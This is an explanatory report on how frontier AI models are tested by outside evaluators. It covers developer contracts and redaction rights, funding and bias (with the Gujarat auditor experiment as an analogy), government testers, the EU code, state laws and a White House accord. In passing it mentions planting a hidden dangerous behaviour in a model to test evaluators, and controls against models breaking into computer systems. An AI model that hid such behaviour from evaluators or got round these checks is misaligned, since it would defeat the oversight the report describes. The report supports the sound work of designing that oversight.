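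A test result for open weights also has to remain valid for longer, and OpenAI expects people to keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If that makes an API model more dangerous than expected, the developer can add safeguards after release. With open weights, the developer has to leave a margin before release, so a score just below the threshold might justify releasing a model through an API but not publishing its weights. Before anyone can download the final weights, outside evaluators should fine-tune them themselves, or at least examine how the developer did it.

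## Contracts, payment and the independence of evaluators

A private evaluator has to accept the developer's terms to test a model before release. Those terms affect what the evaluator can tell the public, and its funding affects how willing it may be to say something unwelcome.

### What a private evaluator signs

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Under these terms, evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, education and academic publication. They must get OpenAI's written permission to disclose confidential information and its written approval of the text before they publish.

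OpenAI defines confidential information broadly. It includes what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the contract's terms. It also includes non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. An evaluator who found that an unreleased model could plan a cyberattack would therefore need permission to say so. The definition excludes information that was already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly got from someone else. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

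These terms loosen once the model is released. OpenAI counts a model as non-public only if the general public does not have it by the date the evaluator proposes to publish. One excerpt also lifts confidentiality from noncommercial research results from the public version. But the definition applies to each version and snapshot of a model, so an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version could stay confidential long after the launch. To publish freely, an evaluator might have to repeat its tests on the public product, with its refusals and filters in place.

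The excerpts come from more than one agreement, and clauses that OpenAI did not publish may change their effect. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but contain no exception for an evaluator who wants to warn people about a danger.

For its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The two organisations informally understood that the team would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it could also freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. But OpenAI kept its legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

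This right mattered because METR had relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge how dangerous the model was. If unpublished scores had indicated greater danger, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so. There is no sign that OpenAI would have done this, but an informal understanding is least reliable when a finding threatens a major launch, and those are the findings the public most needs to hear.

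### Why developers review reports, and what they let evaluators publish

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual mistakes. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. METR considers this kind of review very reasonable because it lets developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold.

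A company that can redact an evaluator's report can remove an embarrassing conclusion as well as a trade secret, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it removed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

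Other developers have different terms. The table is based on a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Much of the information in that comparison came from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer | What outside evaluators could publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
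| OpenAI | Independent tests of a released model without approval, and pre-release work after review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right listed; company staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports |
| xAI | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports without approval, once the model was public |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

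Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but the evaluator it named belongs to a Chinese government ministry, which may have its own reasons to withhold a finding. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards include about outside tests, so an evaluator's own report is a better source for its views.

A better contract would let the developer remove specific facts but give it no control over the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in METR's autumn study roughly followed this approach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate versions of the report for different readers. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded and what they could not establish. The company could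 dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators but could not suppress it. The oversight body and the panel would have to be created first. A developer could adopt a simpler arrangement now by listing in the contract the kinds of detail it may remove and letting the evaluator say publicly whether the redactions weakened the report.

### Who pays for the tests

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both. It says that payment never depends on the results, and some assessors turn it down. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR also uses these for research and engineering, so losing them would affect that work as well as its evaluations.

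| Source of support | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the developer | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | The evaluator wants the company to hire it again |
| Free model use from the developer | No salaries depend on the developer | The developer can stop providing it |
| Donors | The evaluator can afford to lose a developer's goodwill | Donations are unpredictable and may be too small |
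| Government | The evaluator does not need the developer's money | Budgets change with politics, and public salaries may be too low to attract experts |
| A common pool | Developers pay without choosing their evaluator | Somebody has to run the pool and make developers contribute |

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that donations have helped fill the funding gap but cannot support the field as it grows. It proposes a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up with money from its founding members. This would weaken an evaluator's tie to any one developer. However, the Forum is the developers' industry body, so they could still influence the fund as a group, and a company could stop contributing if it disliked the results.

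Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for the board and cannot take the money back. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

The proposal would make AI developers' contributions compulsory. American law already requires public companies to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. A separate administrator would collect the developers' money and choose an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would submit test plans as bids, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. The developer could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. Evaluators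 would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat.

This is the most convincing of the payment models, but it needs legislation and several new institutions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests two rules that evaluators could adopt now: no evaluator should depend on a single funder for its survival, and AI companies should have no seats on an evaluator's board.

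### Bias without a bribe

The hope of another contract can influence an evaluator even when its fee does not depend on the result. Suppose an evaluator normally has a 90% chance of being rehired after each job. If it gets the next contract, it can expect ten contracts on average, including that one (1 ÷ 0.1). If a harsh report would cut its chance of getting the next contract to 60%, the evaluator would lose an average of three future contracts (0.3 × 10) by writing one, even if the developer offered no bribe and made no threat.

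Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Many risky securities got top ratings. The bias also seems to grow with the money at stake. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business to lose.

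Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer can still withdraw access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on technology companies' resources. Such researchers may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. Losing access may be a stronger threat than losing a fee, because an evaluator cannot test unreleased models without it.

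Friendships may also affect evaluators' independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Evaluators who learned about AI risk in the same circles as company employees may also worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones, even if they are honest.

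METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic later gave METR much more access. This suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access, at least when the developer wants to be seen as open to criticism. But this is only one case, and METR's finding did not block a release. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that evaluators softened or the tests they chose not to run.

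### The experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce this kind of bias comes from a study of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year. As safeguards, auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements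 they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these back-checks.
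- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Reporting was especially inaccurate for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. They also reported that nearly three quarters of plants were just below the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range.

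Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found that the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% by the summary's measure, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

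Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements, and a higher fee does little if plants can still secretly pay auditors with little risk of discovery. Back-checks are weaker if plants can keep rehiring lenient auditors. Some evidence, though not from the random assignment, suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

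### Which parts could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because there are only a few frontier developers and they can afford to pay into a fund. The fee would have to cover a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, or evaluators would have the same reason to cut corners as the auditors in Gujarat. It would also have to vary by job, because a small update needs much less work than a new model.

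Random assignment would be much harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same kind of work. AI has few qualified evaluators, and they specialise. A biology group such as SecureBio can't replace a company that tests models' hacking skills. If only two organisations can test for a certain danger, choosing between them at random achieves little, and a conflict of interest could rule one of them out. If evaluators changed often, knowledge would also be lost. A new team at Anthropic would have to relearn much of what METR's staff discovered in their eleven weeks there.

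An independent body could choose the evaluator, even from a very short list. That would stop a developer from punishing a harsh report by hiring someone else next time. The shortage of evaluators also gives them some protection, because a developer that drops a respected one may struggle to find another whose approval means as much.

Back-checks could work well for automated tests because a saved checkpoint, unlike a factory's emissions, doesn't change from day to day. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests with the same harness and read some of the transcripts. The developer would have to keep the checkpoint available and give the second evaluator the same access as the first.

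A back-check, in which a second team repeats the evaluation, would be less useful for a broader judgement such as whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, because nobody can measure that directly, as engineers can measure smoke from a chimney. Two competent teams may disagree, or may agree on the wrong answer because they used the same weak test. A bonus for accuracy, if judged by back-checks, would then reward evaluators for agreeing with each other.

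For these judgements, it may be better to test evaluators on a model with a known problem. Kalkar and colleagues recommend testing evaluators' skills the way forensic laboratories test their staff, if possible mixing the tests into ordinary work so that evaluators do not know which cases are real. A developer or government body could train a dangerous hidden behaviour into a model and see whether the evaluators found and reported it. This would test their skill and their willingness to deliver bad news.

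There are two reasons not to expect the same 80% improvement in AI. First, nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent measurements, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. Bias is more likely to affect which tests they choose, how hard they try to get a model to succeed at them and how they word their conclusions. Second, Gujarat's regulator could act on an accurate report by shutting a plant or cutting off its electricity. An accurate report on an AI model will achieve less if the developer can ignore it.

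### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside tests, is meant to protect evaluators' independence without changing who hires them. Under the standard, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model whatever they like, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. They should control the scope of the test, the methods and the presentation of the results, and explain publicly how they did the work. People should not evaluate a company if they or a close relative directly hold its shares.

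The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research organisation RAND. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). But the standard's effect depends on the contracts that evaluators accept. In 2026, METR worked under terms that let a developer block its conclusions, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluator's control over how it presents them. Adan and colleagues are concerned that the standards, written mostly by organisations that already had good access and resources, may not suit evaluators in poorer countries who must rely on other people's computers and short-term credits.

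*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also state how much confidence readers can have in their conclusions. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how strong an audit's conclusions are, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what evaluators can see.

AAL-1 matches best practice in January 2026, when auditors still relied heavily on what companies told them and could draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on companies' claims and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

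At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, which would make the audit strong enough to support agreements between countries. The Decoder calls this "treaty-grade" assurance. Neither level was technically or organisationally possible when the paper appeared.

The levels would help readers see that two reports with similar conclusions can deserve very different amounts of trust. They would not stop a developer from choosing a friendly auditor, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They want another body to check auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators who would gain business from more audits, but most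 of these proposals would restrict those organisations.

Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator should not sell advice to a company it evaluates. Accounting law already limits such sales by financial auditors, because an auditor might be lenient with a client to protect a more profitable consulting contract. The rule would be especially relevant to consulting firms such as Accenture, which Anthropic has brought in as an evaluator. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 lets developers choose their own outside auditors, so such conflicts may become more common.

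### Legal protection for independent testers

Some researchers avoid developers' contracts by testing models that are already public. They have more freedom to publish, but a company can close their accounts or threaten legal action if they try to get past its safeguards. The law can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test in good faith and follow certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear safe harbours for outside evaluators as a way to learn more than developers choose to reveal.

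The conditions matter because testing can cause harm. A researcher might publish a working method for getting weapons advice, or damage someone else's computer while testing a model's hacking skills. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, leaving careless ones responsible for the damage they do. A draft American bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go much further by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might encourage more organisations to enter the field, but it could also protect an evaluator who carelessly approved a dangerous model.

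A safe harbour for testing public models would not necessarily help an evaluator who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. If METR found a serious danger in an unreleased model and the developer refused to let it publish, METR might still have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking its contract. A law could let evaluators report serious dangers to a government body in confidence, whatever their contracts say. The developer's trade secrets would not become public, and the government body would know about the danger before the launch.

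## Government testers, voluntary agreements and laws

Governments already test some frontier models before release. The British and American testers rely mainly on developers' consent, while the European Union and three American states have passed laws imposing duties on them. Few of these laws require anyone outside the company to test a model before its release.

### What a government tester can and cannot do

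If a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, a private evaluator may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is secret. A government scientist with a security clearance can check it. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups have tried to build a weapon and where they got stuck, so testers can concentrate on the kind of help that would have made a difference to those groups.

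US CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets national security expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments and that developers frequently provide models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

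A government can also act on what it finds. If testers learn that a model can break into a common type of software, officials can warn the organisations that use that software and help them fix it before the model is released. A private evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement may not be free to warn anyone.

But UK AISI and US CAISI are not regulators, so they cannot block a release or make a developer hand over a model. Secrecy also makes their work less useful. If a finding is classified, the public cannot check it, and the developer's engineers may need security clearances to learn exactly what to fix.

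Government testers do not need developers' money, but they answer to politicians with their own aims. The Trump administration renegotiated CAISI's agreements to match its AI policy and made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI is therefore supposed to both scrutinize American developers and help them, which may make it awkward for CAISI to report that a leading American model is dangerous.

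### The agreements behind UK AISI and US CAISI

The British government launched UK AISI around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament passed no law to create it or give it a right to access models, so developers can decide what to provide and when. For example, the institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

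The American body also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before a release. It also announced no minimum testing time and no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating.

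### The unpublished federal framework

Four weeks later, President Trump gave other agencies a larger role. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several departments to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models", and the agencies use a classified set of tests to make that judgement.

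Under the executive order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may include companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. It also rules out using this part of the order to require a licence or permit for new models.

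CAISI's position is weaker under this order than its agreements might suggest. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, was consulted on the design, but the order does not name it among the offices that the NSA director consults about a particular model. The NSA has relevant expertise that CAISI lacks. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have uses for the dangerous abilities it is supposed to assess.

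The White House showed companies the finished framework on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access. Companies were encouraged to send versions close to the one they would release.

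The limits on employees would apply only in the last weeks before release, so they would not cover earlier internal deployment. Testing a nearly finished version also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the government finds.

The framework excludes open-weight models. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw such a model after its release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exclusion seems to cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could do little about the Chinese models, but it could cover American open-weight ones.

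Objections came from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted to put a civilian agency in charge, one whose work people could see and question. The government could partly answer each complaint by publishing the definitions and procedures, while still keeping the test questions secret.

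### Testing, disclosure and audit are different duties

A law can require a developer to test a model before release, disclose whether outsiders tested it, or hire someone to audit whether the company followed the rules. It can impose any of these duties without the others, and people often describe these narrower requirements as "independent oversight."

A developer could meet both a duty to disclose and a duty to be audited while releasing a powerful model that no outsider has tested. It can satisfy the first by publishing a report stating that no outside evaluators took part. An auditor may then confirm that the report was accurate and that the company followed its own safety framework.

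Only a duty to test would have changed what happened before the launch. The law would also have to require outside testers, since a developer could otherwise do all the testing itself. The difference between these duties matters in all the rules below.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

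The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice, not the Act itself. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can try to show compliance in another way.

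Under Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter, evaluation teams should have suitable expertise, enough computing power and staff, and adequate access to the model and information about it. Where appropriate, access can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also have enough time, usually at least 20 business days.

Under Appendix 3.5, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, and must give those evaluators the resources described in Appendix 3.4. Developers also may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, because they could otherwise learn the private test questions and train later models to do well on them.

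There are two exceptions to outside testing:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model whose risks the developer has already assessed or that meets the code's other conditions.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer then has to take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

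The first exception is sensible for a minor update, but it depends on the developer correctly judging that the new model is no more dangerous, which is partly what an outside test is meant to find out. The second deals with the shortage of evaluators without letting a developer simply assert that nobody was available. A 20-day search followed by 20 days of testing would take eight weeks, so a developer has to start well before its launch date.

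Developers send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. If they used no outside evaluators, they have to explain why an exception applied. They publish summaries of their safety framework and model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore know why a model had no outside test when the public does not.

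The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Neither UK AISI nor US CAISI has comparable powers. However, these powers apply to models on the European market, and developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch.

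### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law's full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

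A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, how it uses the results when deciding on a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns much larger disasters, and a framework designed only for those would miss many of the harms the law covers.

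A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Many companies need no separate document because a system card can contain this information. Giving the model to an evaluator does not count as releasing it.

SB 53 therefore requires developers to disclose outside testing but does not generally require them to arrange it. A developer could be fined for skipping an outside test it promised in its framework, but a promise to use outsiders "as appropriate" would be much harder to enforce. The law may even discourage firm promises, since a developer can't be fined for declining to make them.

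The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, usually every three months. It protects employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities, but this does not help an outside evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

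Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without outside verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for claims about dangerous abilities, because an official can see that a company has not published a report but cannot easily tell from a published report that the company tested the model badly. The final law left out the annual audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis.

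New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

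From then on, large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report on their models and disclose certain information to the state. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier for large developers. Like California, New York does not require an outside test before each release, and it does not require an audit.

Summaries of New York's penalties differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a limit of $1 million per violation. Hochul's office gave limits of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones when she announced the agreement in December 2025. Either amount is small for a leading developer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may do more than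 the fine to make American developers comply.

### The annual audit in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, becoming the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

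The law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the state and pay a fee, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. The duty to publish a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that date or 90 days after a company becomes a large developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

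The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. It also requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. An audit under the act covers whether the company complied with its duties on frameworks, reports and risk assessments, and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance.

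Auditors must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. They are entitled to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These rules protect trade secrets, but a ban on notes would make it hard to compare hundreds of pages of evidence or explain a disputed finding later.

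The auditor must describe its methods, any conflicts of interest and any significant departures from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the state. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. This gives readers more than a developer's own claim that it followed its framework, although they may not see the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion.

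Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules would stop an obvious bribe, but the developer still chooses its auditor each year, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms there.

A more basic limitation is that an auditor does not have to test a model, so an audit checks the company's conduct and only indirectly how dangerous its models are. If a framework contains only vague commitments to outside testing, an auditor may find that the company complied even though no outside evaluator tested its models. The audit could still reveal that the developer ignored its own test results or failed to run a test it had promised.

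A developer that fails to arrange an audit, publish a required document or follow its framework could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish each year's report, so a slow audit could cover models that the company has already replaced.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The companies may hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

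Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

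The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also made a weaker promise, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

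The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a reasonable priority after the break-ins of 2026. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not started work. None of the dated commitments specifies how much access the auditor gets, what it must publish, or whether it should test a model before release.

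The accord could still be useful. It covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, and it makes the boards partly responsible for checking compliance. If a company misses a deadline, the administration can embarrass it publicly, though officials might not do this to a company they also see as important to American power.

### The rules side by side

The table is current as of early December 2026. It leaves out the testing agreements with UK AISI and CAISI and the unpublished federal framework, all of which are voluntary.

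| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadlines 31 December |
| Who is covered | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, heaviest duties for large ones | Same limits as California | Six companies that signed |
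| Must outsiders test before release? | Yes under the code, with two exceptions | No | No | No | Not in the dated commitments |
| Access for outsiders | Adequate access, information, time and resources | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Auditor gets all materials reasonably needed | Not in the dated commitments |
| What the public gets | Summaries where necessary | Safety framework, and risk summaries that disclose outside involvement | Safety framework and reports similar to California's | California's disclosures plus a redacted audit report | Roadmap for safety controls |
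| Outside compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December, no date to finish |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations by the governor's summary | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |

### The case for making checks compulsory

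Voluntary testing is weakest when a developer has the most reason to avoid it. A company that is behind its rivals, short of money or worried about a bad result can shorten or skip the test. Careful developers are then at a disadvantage because they launch later. A rule that applied to all developers would reduce this disadvantage, because competitors would have to spend similar time and money on testing.

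Compulsory checks would also cover companies that never agreed to voluntary ones. This matters because one developer's model can put everyone at risk, including people who have never used it. Disclosure lets customers avoid an untested model, but it does not protect them from someone else using that model in an attack.

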